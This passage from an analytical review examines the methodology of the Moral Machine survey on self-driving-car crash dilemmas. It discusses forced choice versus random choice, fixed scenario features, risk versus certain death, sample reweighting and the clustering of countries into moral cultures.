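An earlier survey of 330 people found a similar division. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, Wintersberger, Frison and colleagues (2017) report that slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, yet respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right. Researchers have also considered random choice when discussing whether people would buy a car that might sacrifice them. In *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, Bodenschatz (2025) suggests that a car could randomise between protecting its user and saving several others, which would give buyers some protection without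 always putting them first.

### What a coin toss can mean

When a survey offers a coin toss as an answer, researchers usually assume that people choose it when the other options seem equally good. If so, forcing a choice does little harm to the results, because undecided people will split evenly and cancel each other out.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could instead choose to flip a coin.

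| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% | 17% | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If the 30% who chose the coin toss had been split evenly between the patients, the more popular patient would have ended up with 77%, which was significantly different statistically from 83%. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who chose the coin toss would have voted for the more popular patient in a forced choice, so they leaned towards one patient but did not want that preference to decide the outcome.

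In one of the researchers' examples, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. The answers on gender in Bigman and Gray's first study had followed the same pattern.

McElfresh and colleagues then built five models of why people are undecided. Each gives patient i a value u(i), based on the three features, and gives each possible answer a score. In the simplest model, the scores are:

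- u(i) − u(j) for choosing patient i over patient j
- u(j) − u(i) for choosing patient j over patient i
- λ for flipping a coin, where λ is a threshold that differs from person to person

The probability of an answer with score S is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all three answers. Suppose that u(i) is 0.5 higher than u(j) and λ is 1. The person then flips a coin 55% of the time, chooses patient i 33% of the time and chooses patient j 12% of the time. If the coin option is removed and the other two answers keep their proportions, the person chooses patient i 73% of the time. Someone who saw only these forced choices would infer a solid preference, even though the person would usually flip a coin if allowed to.

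The other models have the same structure but differ in the reason for flipping the coin. To compare them, the researchers gave 132 new participants 40 pairs of patients each and analysed the responses of the 106 who used the coin at least once.

| When the person flips a coin | People for whom this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients have nearly the same value | 29 |
| Both patients have a high value | 22 |
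| One patient has a much higher value | 11 |
| Both patients have a low value | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

For most of the others, the best fit was a neural network that matched the answers it had learned from but predicted new ones poorly. Each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so the individual classifications are uncertain. In the third model, people flip a coin precisely when one patient has a much stronger claim, which is also hard to make sense of. But the usual assumption, which corresponds to the first row, clearly did not describe everyone.

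The second row may be the most relevant to car crashes, where a person might refuse to choose because both victims matter too much. Someone who sees no difference between the victims would give the same answer, but the two people might react very differently to a car that chose for them. Flanigan and Si similarly distinguish conflict, when strong priorities favor opposite choices, from indifference, when no strong priority applies. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when people did not say whether they were conflicted or indifferent.

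## What every scenario held fixed

Even a visitor who was free to flip a coin would have been flipping it for a car without brakes. Awad and colleagues varied who the characters were, what the signals showed and where the car was heading, but six features stayed the same in all of the nearly 26 million possible scenarios:

- **Failed brakes.** The car could steer but not stop.
- **Two outcomes.** There was no way to save everyone or to share the danger between the groups.
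- **Certain death.** Everyone in the group that the visitor did not save died.
- **Complete knowledge.** Visitors knew exactly who would die, down to some people's occupations.
- **A view from above.** Visitors looked down on the scene as onlookers and had no place in it.
- **A car as the agent.** The question was always about a self-driving car, never a human driver.

Every scenario in the Moral Machine experiment presented deaths as certain. Because the team collected no answers about possible deaths for comparison, the 39.61 million decisions cannot show how much that certainty influenced people's choices.

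A fixed feature can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one visitor wants to endanger as few people as possible, and another wants to minimise expected deaths (the number of people in danger multiplied by each person's chance of dying). In the Moral Machine, the two would always agree about numbers, because everyone in danger was certain to die. But if a car must either kill one person for certain or give each of five people a 10% chance of dying, the first visitor would sacrifice the one person. The second would steer towards the five, because 5 × 0.1 is only 0.5 expected deaths. The survey's strong preference for sparing larger groups could come from either view.

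### Text, pictures and virtual reality

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested the influence of the medium in *How does the method change what we measure?*. In each trial, participants faced two lanes with an obstacle in each and chose which obstacle to spare. The obstacles were animals or people of different ages and either sex. The 85 participants in the first experiment, mostly from a German university, saw half the trials as a realistic road from the driver's seat and half as words on a grey background. Roughly half wore a virtual reality headset and had about four seconds to decide. The others used an ordinary screen and had no time limit.

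In this experiment and a second one, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10% and women in about 60%, with only small differences between the formats. So the medium did not change the direction of the Moral Machine's findings on age and gender. The first experiment is less informative about the size of those preferences because it had so few participants. The researchers could rule out only large effects of the headset on the preference for women, and their results for age were inconclusive.

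In the second experiment, with 93 people who all wore headsets, elderly characters were spared more often in the realistic scenes than in the text. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" may make age more noticeable than a picture does, but some participants said they took longer to tell elderly people from other adults in the realistic scenes.

The preference for the young was weaker in trials of this experiment that allowed only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds for an answer. Participants may have mistaken some characters for others. Of all these experiments, these trials came closest to removing the complete knowledge that Moral Machine visitors had. Engineers object to such dilemmas partly because a car's sensor data always contain noise, as Krügel (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. If a car followed a rule to save children but sometimes mistook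 short adults for children, it would kill people by mistake. The Moral Machine can't show whether people would still want that rule despite such mistakes.

In the Moral Machine itself, effects were larger among visitors who had opened the written description, and they had the same direction on phones, which showed one outcome at a time. Both results suggest that the direction of the published effects does not depend on how easily visitors could read the pictures. But neither comparison was randomised, because visitors chose their device and whether to open the description. Everyone also saw the same kind of picture from above, so these checks cannot show whether a different view would have changed the results.

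An unclear picture can reverse an effect as well as weaken it. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) adapted the Moral Machine's pictures for *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which reports seven studies. In the sixth, with 608 people, they expected participants to sacrifice a pedestrian more often for crossing at a red light, but participants did so less often. The researchers then noticed that the red light could be taken as a signal to the car. For the last study, they redrew the scene with a green light for the car and red lights for the pedestrians, and the odds of sacrificing pedestrians were 3.6 times as high when the pedestrians were jaywalking. The Moral Machine's visitors also favoured people crossing legally, so most of them probably understood its signals.

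### Imagining a place in the scene

Frank and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people decide differently when they imagine being involved. In their first study, a self-driving car had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. Participants imagined being one of the two or an observer, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to answer. Most participants in all three roles sacrificed the passenger, even when they imagined being the passenger themselves. Among the 609 people in the analysis, 32.4% of those in the passenger's place sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those in the pedestrian's place and 30.7% of observers.

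The seventh study, at a Danish laboratory, had a different result. Each of 128 people judged 28 scenes from all three perspectives, for a total of 10,752 decisions. The scenes varied in the number of people on each side, the presence of children, jaywalking and the car's direction.

| Participants imagined being | Saved the pedestrians, 5-second limit | Saved the pedestrians, 60-second limit |
|---|---|---|
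| A pedestrian | 68% | 57% |
| An observer | 61% | 50% |
| A passenger | 45% | 42% |

The Moral Machine's effect of about 0.1 in favour of pedestrians means that participants spared them in about 55% of choices. Putting participants inside the car reversed this preference in the laboratory but changed only its size in the first study. The preference evidently depends on whose position people have in mind. Laboratory participants also favoured larger groups, children and people obeying the signal, as the Moral Machine's participants did, but the researchers report these results only for the three perspectives combined.

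Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) suggest a limit to this self-interest in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. They showed people dilemmas from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, in virtual reality and in simple animations. In the pedestrian's position, people preferred to endanger the car's occupants rather than themselves, but they showed no preference for saving themselves when that meant endangering other pedestrians. Perspective therefore seems to matter most when the choice is between the car's occupants and pedestrians, and its effect is no particular reason to doubt the survey's results for fitness or status.

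Time limits also affected the answers. In the first study by Frank and colleagues, participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time when they had 5 seconds and 36.5% when they had 30. However, the researchers excluded 198 of the original 807 people for answering too slowly in the short condition or too quickly in the long one, so the groups may have differed in more than the time they had. In the laboratory study, the limits were enforced and nobody was excluded, and the gap was smaller, at 11 percentage points for observers. More time reduced the preference for sparing pedestrians but did not reverse it. The Moral Machine had no timer, so its result presumably mixes quick answers with considered ones.

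Even where the passenger sat affected people's choices. In the fifth study, 302 people saw the passenger either in the back or in what would normally be the driver's seat, although the car drove itself and the picture showed no steering wheel. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrian to save the passenger were 2.2 times as high when the passenger sat in the back. Frank and colleagues think people held the person in front partly responsible.

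### A human driver

In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) tested whether people judge a human driver and a self-driving car by different standards. They showed participants crashes that had already happened, in which the driver or the car had killed either the person inside the vehicle or one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated each action from 1, "very reprehensible", to 6, "very justifiable".

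In the first experiment, 360 people rated the human driver's actions 3.64 on average and the self-driving car's 3.18. In the second, with 755 people, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86. A self-driving car with a system called "Alina" averaged 3.11, so giving the system a human name closed about half of the gap.

The driver's advantage barely affected people's preferences for sparing pedestrians and for saving more lives. In the second experiment, participants rated killing the person inside above killing one pedestrian, by 0.67 points when a human was driving and 0.62 when the unnamed car was. With five pedestrians, these margins rose to 1.71 and 1.80. The first experiment had shown small differences in how participants applied these preferences to drivers and cars, but the larger second experiment did not reproduce them.

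Kallioinen and colleagues also found that people judged human drivers and self-driving cars largely alike, but favoured minimising harm somewhat more strongly when the car drove itself. If that difference is real, the preference for sparing larger groups in the Moral Machine may be slightly stronger than it would have been with human drivers.

The lower ratings for cars still matter for a project about public acceptance. If people dislike both of a car's options more than they would dislike a driver's, the extra dislike cancels out when they have to pick one. A survey of this kind could find identical preferences for drivers and cars even if people were willing to forgive only the drivers.

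### Deaths that may not happen

Critics of trolley problems often argue that people judge risks quite differently from certain deaths. Krügel and Matthias Uhl tested this with 1,011 Americans in three online studies, which Krügel describes in the thesis. In the standard trolley problem, 92% thought one person should die to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% thought so.

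In the second study, the chance that the trolley would kill the five people fell to 80%, 50% and then 20%, while diverting it would still certainly kill one person. Support for diverting it declined gradually, reaching 49% when the chance was 20%. The expected number of deaths was then one for either option (5 × 0.2 = 1).

Minimising expected deaths does not fully explain these choices. If it did, nearly everyone would have gone on diverting the trolley at 80% and 50%, when staying on course meant 4 and 2.5 expected deaths. The gradual decline shows that some participants gave the five people's chance of survival more weight than this calculation does.

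The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either five road workers or one. The risk to the one worker was 1%, and the risk to the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were almost the same as in the second study, even though an accident was now very unlikely. Uncertainty gradually weakened the preference for larger groups. When both sides faced the same risk, 90% still protected the five.

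de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) found a similar pattern in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, where they replaced certain death with a risk of injury. In four experiments, most participants programmed their own car to save five pedestrians rather than the driver, but their choices depended on how they perceived the risks.

These experiments still offered two options. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gave a representative sample of 1,807 Germans a slider instead. Each person placed a self-driving car at one of 99 positions between two other vehicles. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and the middle position minimized the overall risk of a collision. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

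On average, participants left more room for the vehicle with more people in it. When the self-driving car was empty, they placed it about 2 steps farther from a neighbouring car for each extra passenger in that car. With five people on one side and one on the other, this adds up to a shift of about 9 steps compared with one person on each side. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants knew that the middle was safest for the self-driving car. Most people who moved it off the middle were therefore probably accepting a higher chance of a crash so that any crash would be more likely to involve the vehicle with fewer people.

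The direction is the same as in the Moral Machine, but the average response was a compromise, which Moral Machine visitors could not choose. The average may also hide a division between people who stayed in the middle and people who moved far from it.

Whether participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car made no significant difference. This contrasts with the Danish laboratory study, where participants who imagined being passengers had to choose between their own certain death and someone else's. People may be willing to accept a slightly higher risk for others but not to die for them. If so, the certainty of death in the Moral Machine's scenes may also have affected how its visitors treated passengers.

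### A car that can brake

The Moral Machine's weakest effect, 0.06 for staying on course, may be due in large part to the failed brakes. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019), the car has working brakes. When a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it, the car can either make an emergency stop in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the sidewalk. The chance of hitting the pedestrian is 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander is either 50% or unknown.

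According to a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *To crash or swerve?* (2018), more than 85% of the 872 participants in the first experiment preferred to stay in the lane, and about 70% did when the risk to the bystander was unknown. On the scale used for the Moral Machine's effects, these majorities are about 0.7 and 0.4. Nobody swerved when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. People also tended to prefer staying when both risks were 50%.

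In a second experiment, 766 people judged the car after the event. If it had stayed in its lane, their view of what it should have done was the same whether or not it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% thought swerving was right when it had hit no one, but fewer than 20% thought so when it had hit someone. A company whose car swerves therefore takes a greater risk with public opinion than one whose car brakes in its lane.

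These results point in the same direction as the Moral Machine's finding but suggest a far stronger preference. Part of the difference arises because Meder and colleagues gave participants no ages or occupations to consider. The effect of staying on course was also larger, at 0.30, in the Moral Machine's scenes with one man, one woman and no signal.

But having similar victims on both sides is not enough to produce a strong preference for staying on course. When Frank and colleagues reversed the car's initial direction in scenes with one passenger and one pedestrian, participants' choices did not change significantly. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, 2025) used the Moral Machine's characters and also recorded the brain activity of 34 people. It reproduced the preferences for humans, larger groups and pedestrians,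 but found no significant preference for staying on course.

The preference for staying on course was strongest when staying meant braking hard and swerving endangered someone on the sidewalk. Meder and colleagues introduced both features together, so their results do not show which mattered more. Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response, because of the limits of tyre grip and of what a car can know in an emergency. The Moral Machine's cars had failed brakes, which ruled out that response, so the 0.06 measures reluctance to change course, not support for an emergency stop.

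### Ordinary traffic and the driver's character

Visitors to the Moral Machine also never learned why the car was on the road or how it had been driving. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), which concerns minor incidents with human drivers, includes such information. In one story, a parent who is either caring or abusive is rushing a child to school and reaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

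The first study analysed the answers of 457 professional ethicists, after the researchers excluded 339 others, mostly for incomplete or uniform answers. Participants read the stories or watched them as animated videos, then rated the driver's action from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

| Difference between stories | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
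| Obeying a traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

In the second study, 146 students watched videos on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect on their personal ratings, at 3.27 points, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rules and 0.73 for avoiding a collision.

None of this changes the direction or size of a Moral Machine finding, because participants did not choose between victims. The driver was also the one who broke the rule, whereas the Moral Machine asked about jaywalking by the potential victims. The study is more useful as a warning that the medium can affect judgments, since the effect of obeying a rule reversed between text and video. Sütfeld and colleagues found no such reversal, but their participants only had to recognise an animal or a person's age and sex, while a video of an abusive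 parent can convey much more than a sentence about one.

The reversal may not replicate. Cecchini and colleagues report that an earlier study with the same texts and similar participants found the expected preference for obeying the rules, and they have no compelling explanation for the difference.

### The case for simple scenes

The same videos show why many researchers prefer simple scenes. Viewers may have cared little about the collision because it was minor, or because the cruelty at the start had distracted them, and the experiment can't show which. In the Moral Machine, a man and a woman could change places while everything else stayed the same, so if visitors then chose differently, gender was the reason. Simple pictures are also cheap and easy to put online, which is why Sütfeld and colleagues call them the economical choice. A headset study could not have collected enough answers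 to compare nine dimensions across more than a hundred countries.

This defence justifies comparing how much the features mattered in the scenes that visitors saw, but not applying the same numbers to cars that can brake or to deaths that may not happen. Isolating a cause also doesn't require everything else to stay fixed. The team varied the crossing signals at random and could still measure the effect of age. It could have varied the brakes or the victims' chance of survival in the same way, and with 2.3 million respondents it had more than enough answers to do so. The obstacles were practical, since probabilities would have needed more text on a site designed to have very little, and some visitors would have misunderstood them.

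Kallioinen and colleagues present another defence, from Bonnefon and other members of the Moral Machine team. On this view, the dilemmas represent choices about who is put at risk over millions of journeys, and are not meant to resemble individual crashes. For example, self-driving cars might reduce total deaths but make pedestrians a larger share of them. A question in which the deaths are certain is then a simple way of asking which deaths a society would rather accept.

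Krügel and Uhl object that this reading ignores the trade-off between how likely a crash is and how many people it would kill. In their road-worker example, suppose that self-driving cars pass the site 100,000 times and that every accident kills everyone on the side where it happens. If the cars always expose the single worker to a 1% risk, there will be about 1,000 accidents and 1,000 deaths. If they always expose the group of five to a 0.2% risk, there will be about 200 accidents and, again, 1,000 deaths. The death tolls are equal, but the single worker bears five times as much risk under the first policy as each member of the group does under the second. Someone who cares about fairness between individuals may prefer the second policy, and someone who particularly dreads large accidents may prefer the first. Neither concern could show up in scenes where everyone in the car's path was certain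 to die.

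## Who took part and how countries were compared

People came to the Moral Machine site on their own, without being recruited by its team. Many presumably found it through news reports or a result that a friend had shared. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, written by one of the site's creators, more than four million people visited after the media took an interest. A self-selected sample is a problem if the people who took part differ in their moral views from those who did not.

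Most of what the team knows about its visitors comes from the optional survey. The 492,921 people who completed it were about a fifth of the 2.3 million respondents in the *Nature* article. About 70% of them were male and 28% female, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The team added the survey four months after the launch, so it knows little about the earliest visitors. People who completed the survey may also differ from those who skipped it, although the nine effects had the same direction and a similar size in the survey-takers' data and the full data.

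Awad and colleagues argue that these visitors resemble the tech-savvy people who are most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to have an opinion about them and buy them early. They add that their sample is less biased than those in much of psychology and behavioural economics.

The team has little evidence that its visitors fit this description. Someone who takes a quiz about whom a self-driving car should kill may be interested in moral puzzles and not in cars. The optional survey included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, which might have helped to settle the matter, but the team didn't use the answers in the article. Awad and colleagues say it would be hard to confirm that the population they have in mind is 28% female.

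The views of people other than early buyers also count, because they will share the roads with self-driving cars. An 80-year-old pedestrian who will never own one has at least as much at stake as a buyer in a rule that spares the young.

### Reweighting by gender

An unbalanced sample distorts an average only if the over-represented people answer differently from everyone else. Awad and colleagues examined six characteristics from the optional survey. None changed the probability of choosing the more popular side by as much as 0.1. Among the largest differences, men were 0.06 less likely than women to save female characters, and an increase of one standard deviation in religiosity went with a 0.09 higher probability of saving humans over pets. (The article calls the first figure "0.06 percentage point", but the outcome runs from 0 to 1, so it should mean 6 points.)

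These numbers make it possible to estimate what the surplus of men did to the gender result. The published effect of 0.12 corresponds to saving the women in 56% of decisions. Suppose that 70% of respondents were men and 30% women, leaving aside the few who gave another answer. With a gap of 6 points, men must have saved the female characters 54.2% of the time and women 60.2%:

(0.7 × 54.2%) + (0.3 × 60.2%) = 56%

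To give the sexes equal influence, each man's answers get a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 and each woman's a weight of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. The average becomes:

(0.5 × 54.2%) + (0.5 × 60.2%) = 57.2%

The effect rises from 0.12 to about 0.14. This estimate is rough because the 6-point gap is already adjusted for respondents' other characteristics, but it suggests that the surplus of men only slightly weakened the measured preference for women.

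### Reweighting the American respondents

Correcting one characteristic at a time can leave the combinations wrong. A sample might have the right share of men and the right share of young people and still contain too many young men. Post-stratification deals with this by sorting people into cells defined by several characteristics at once. Awad and colleagues did this for the United States:

1. They took the American respondents who had completed the survey and were between 15 and 75 years old, leaving out those who gave their education as vocational training or "other".
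2. They sorted them by age (6 levels), gender (2), income (5) and education (5), which makes 300 cells.
3. They sorted 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey in the same way. The census data filled all 300 cells, but the Moral Machine respondents filled only 280. The team dropped the other 20, which held less than 4% of the census records.
4. They divided each cell's share of the census data by its share of the respondents. If a cell held 2% of the census records but only 0.5% of the respondents, each answer from that cell would count four times.
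5. They estimated the nine effects again with these weights.

The American respondents were younger and more often male than the population, but the correction changed little except the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine. The five strongest effects kept their order and nearly the same size.

The method assumes that the respondents in each cell think like the people in the same cell who did not take part, which the team calls a strong assumption. For example, a 70-year-old woman with a high school diploma and a low income who completes an online quiz about driverless cars has to represent all the similar women who would never have opened it. The problem could be worse for a survey like this one, because some people may have left when asked to choose between an executive and a homeless person. If people who object to ranking lives were missing from every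 cell, weighting could not correct for their absence.

The American analysis is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the main results. It cannot rule out bias in who was willing to play, and the team did not repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries with enough respondents to compare.

### Sample or question format?

Post-stratification reweights the respondents but still relies on their answers to forced-choice questions. Bigman and Gray instead varied the question within recruited American and British samples.

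The website's own visitors also used sliders to answer a different question, as the original team described in its reply, and their answers provide the missing comparison. The table shows the most common answer, or the direction of the average, in each case.

| | Website, two options | Website, sliders | Recruited, two options | Recruited, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, fitness and status | Women, the fit, higher status | Equal treatment | Women, the fit, higher status | Equal treatment |
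| Age | The young | The young | The young | Equal treatment |
| Law | The law-abiding | The law-abiding | The law-abiding | Depends on the wording |
| Group size | The larger group | The larger group | The larger group | The larger group |

Changing the format reversed the results for gender, fitness and status in both samples. Changing the sample while keeping the same format did not reverse them, so for these three the forced choice mattered more than who took part. Neither change affected the direction of the result for group size.

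Age is harder to judge because the gap between the website's slider users and the recruited participants given three options could come from differences between the two groups of people or from the sliders' starting positions. Among the recruited participants alone, however, the difference came from the response format.

### Recruited samples in other countries

The preference for pedestrians was the only effect that changed when the American data were reweighted, and a Swedish survey suggests that its size is also the least certain. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports 12,815 choices by 1,317 members of an online panel, selected to match the Swedish population by sex, age and education. Their average age was 49, and 54% were men.

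In the survey, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car. The car can continue into the rock, killing its passengers, or swerve and kill the people on a pedestrian crossing. Each respondent judged ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. Each respondent saw one randomly assigned type of pedestrian.

| Pedestrians | Choices that spared them | Respondents who spared them every time |
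|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% | 53% |
| Adults crossing at a red light | 61% | 36% |
| Ten-year-old children crossing legally | 89% | 66% |

The differences between the rows agree with the Moral Machine's findings on law and age, in a sample with a much more ordinary mix of people. But the Swedish figure of 78% corresponds to an effect of 0.56, compared with 0.1 in the Moral Machine. The gap is partly because sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so the Swedish figure combines two preferences. Even so, the Moral Machine's effects for sparing pedestrians and staying on course add up to only 0.16.

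The sample may account for some of the remaining gap. The scene may too, because it had no differences in gender, fitness or status to distract respondents from the choice between passengers and pedestrians. Habla and colleagues also told respondents to judge as impartial spectators and not to imagine themselves in the scene. Because the survey changed both the respondents and the question, researchers can't use it to separate these explanations.

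The Swedes also saved the larger group in 64% to 67% of the choices where the numbers differed, though only about 20% of respondents did so every time. A statistical model of the answers implies that the average respondent would spare a lone adult crossing legally unless the car carried about four passengers. The threshold was two passengers for a jaywalker and six for a child.

Respondents could leave a question blank but did so for only 355 of 13,170 choices. Some may still have wanted equal treatment, but nothing in the survey suggested that they could express this by leaving a question blank. The Swedish results help with the question of who took part, but the survey used the same format as the Moral Machine.

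An Australian survey by Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, changed the format by offering a random choice between the justifiable outcomes of six crashes and explaining the legal position in each. Random choice was the most popular answer in five of them. In the sixth, most participants preferred severely injuring a motorcyclist to letting anyone die. Leaving random choice aside, participants preferred that the car hit five jaywalkers rather than swerve into one innocent cyclist, which suggests that lawfulness can outweigh the number of people harmed when people know who is legally at fault.

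These results fit with other evidence that many people like an impartial rule, but they are hard to assess. Rafiee reports neither the sample size nor any percentages, and calls the sample representative because Australia's population is diverse, which does not guarantee that the respondents were. The survey also left out age and the other personal features, on the ground that discriminating by them is unjustified, so it doesn't show whether Australians would want to use them.

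These surveys, like the American and Danish studies by Frank and colleagues, took place in rich Western countries, so they provide little evidence of how well the website's visitors represented the populations of Japan, Saudi Arabia or Mexico.

### How much countries differed

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents, calculating the nine average effects separately for each. The smallest sample had 101 people and the largest 448,125. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the axes of the team's charts.

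| Dimension | Published effect | Approximate range across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Larger groups | 0.51 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| The young | 0.49 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| People crossing legally | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher status | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The fit | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Women | 0.12 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Staying on course | 0.06 | 0 to 0.09 |

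Countries with the most visitors, including the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, count most in the published effects. Awad and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Weighting countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting them by population would give India and China a large share of the total. They think each choice is justifiable and open to criticism.

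How the countries are weighted matters less for the strongest effects. Any weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest country values, so no mix of these countries could reverse the preference for the young or bring it much below 0.4. But a different mix could in principle shrink the gender effect to almost nothing or more than double it.

Chance probably explains some of the variation. If 101 respondents each made 17 decisions, the site's average, only about 260 of those decisions would be about age, giving a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.1. That is enough to move a country from the middle of the range of country scores on age to either end.

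### From nine effects to three clusters

The team then grouped countries with similar results. It first converted each effect to a standardised score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the country's effect, μ is the average of that effect across countries and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries differ. A score of −1 means the country's effect is one standard deviation below average. Each country had nine scores. To measure the distance between two countries, the team squared the differences between their scores, added them up and took the square root.

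Standardising gives the nine dimensions roughly equal influence on how countries are grouped, even when the preference on a dimension is weak. Judging by the ranges above, a difference of 0.03 in the slight preference for staying on course counts about as much as a difference of 0.07 in the preference for sparing the young.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every country in a cluster of its own. At each step, the program merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the variation within clusters, until a single cluster remains. The result looks like a family tree, and the team named its three main branches:

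- **Western:** North America and many European countries, with separate sub-branches for Scandinavian and other Protestant countries and for English-speaking ones.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, together with largely Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, plus France and some places with French influence.

On average, the preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The Western cluster had the strongest preference for keeping the car on course.

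To check whether these clusters merely reflected the site's languages, the team repeated the analysis without the decisions where visitors had opened the written description. The clusters were nearly the same, and the main changes affected the countries with French connections.

### A low score is not a reversed preference

Standardised scores show where a country stands relative to others, so readers can easily mistake a low score for the opposite preference. Suppose the average effect for sparing the young is 0.50 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A country with an effect of 0.42 would score (0.42 − 0.50) / 0.05 = −1.6. It would appear far on the "low" side of a chart, although its participants saved the younger group in 71% of decisions. A country would favour the old only if its effect were below 0, which corresponds to a score below −10.

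The project's public website uses another scale that can be misread in the same way. According to Ng and Kasneci, it ranks 117 countries, giving the one with the weakest preference a score of 0 and the one with the strongest a score of 1. The next table converts four scores for sparing the young back into effects, assuming that the weakest effect is 0.4 and the strongest is 0.6.

| Country | Score on the website | Approximate effect | Decisions for the young |
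|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.54 | 77% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.53 | 76% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.46 | 73% |
| China | 0.10 | 0.42 | 71% |

China's score is less than a sixth of the American score, but the underlying difference is about 5 decisions in 100. Japan has the lowest score for sparing larger groups, 0, but participants from Japan still saved the larger group about 70% of the time.

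### How firm the clusters are

The title of Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* exaggerates the contrast, but the article points out how much countries differ within a region. Japan, which ranked first for sparing pedestrians over passengers, was much closer to Norway (13th) than to China (116th). Awad and colleagues found the three clusters to be alike on this preference and one other, so clusters can evidently have similar averages even when they contain countries at opposite extremes.

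The team also compared its results with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which divides countries into nine cultural groups based on surveys of people's values. It cut its own tree into nine clusters and measured the agreement in two ways. The first measure, purity, is the share of countries that belong to the most common cultural group in their cluster, and it was 59%. The second, which matches each cultural group to only one cluster, was 54%. Both were far higher than in 1,000 random groupings, so the clusters are related to culture. But about four in ten countries were in a cluster where another cultural group was more common. Brazil, for instance, was grouped with Russia, Poland and Kazakhstan, and Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with the United States and the United Kingdom.

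The researchers chose to divide countries into three moral cultures. A clustering program produces groups from any data, and researchers decide how many to keep by choosing where to cut the tree. The team compared its method with others on two measures of how compact and separate the clusters were. With small numbers of clusters, a different rival method did better on each measure. The broad regional pattern is credible, but another reasonable method might have put the boundaries elsewhere.

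### What the cultural correlations add

Awad and colleagues cite comparisons with outside data as support for the survey's validity, despite its self-selected sample. They measured how far each country's nine effects were from those of the United States and compared this with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey. Across 72 countries, the correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Visitors from more individualistic countries also had stronger preferences for sparing larger groups (correlation 0.50) and the young (0.43).

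Random clicking would not produce such patterns, so the site did record real differences between its visitors. The correlations are much weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because all the distances and rankings would be the same if self-selection had raised the age effect by 0.1 in every country. They also cannot show whether the forced choice biased the results, since visitors everywhere answered the same kind of question.

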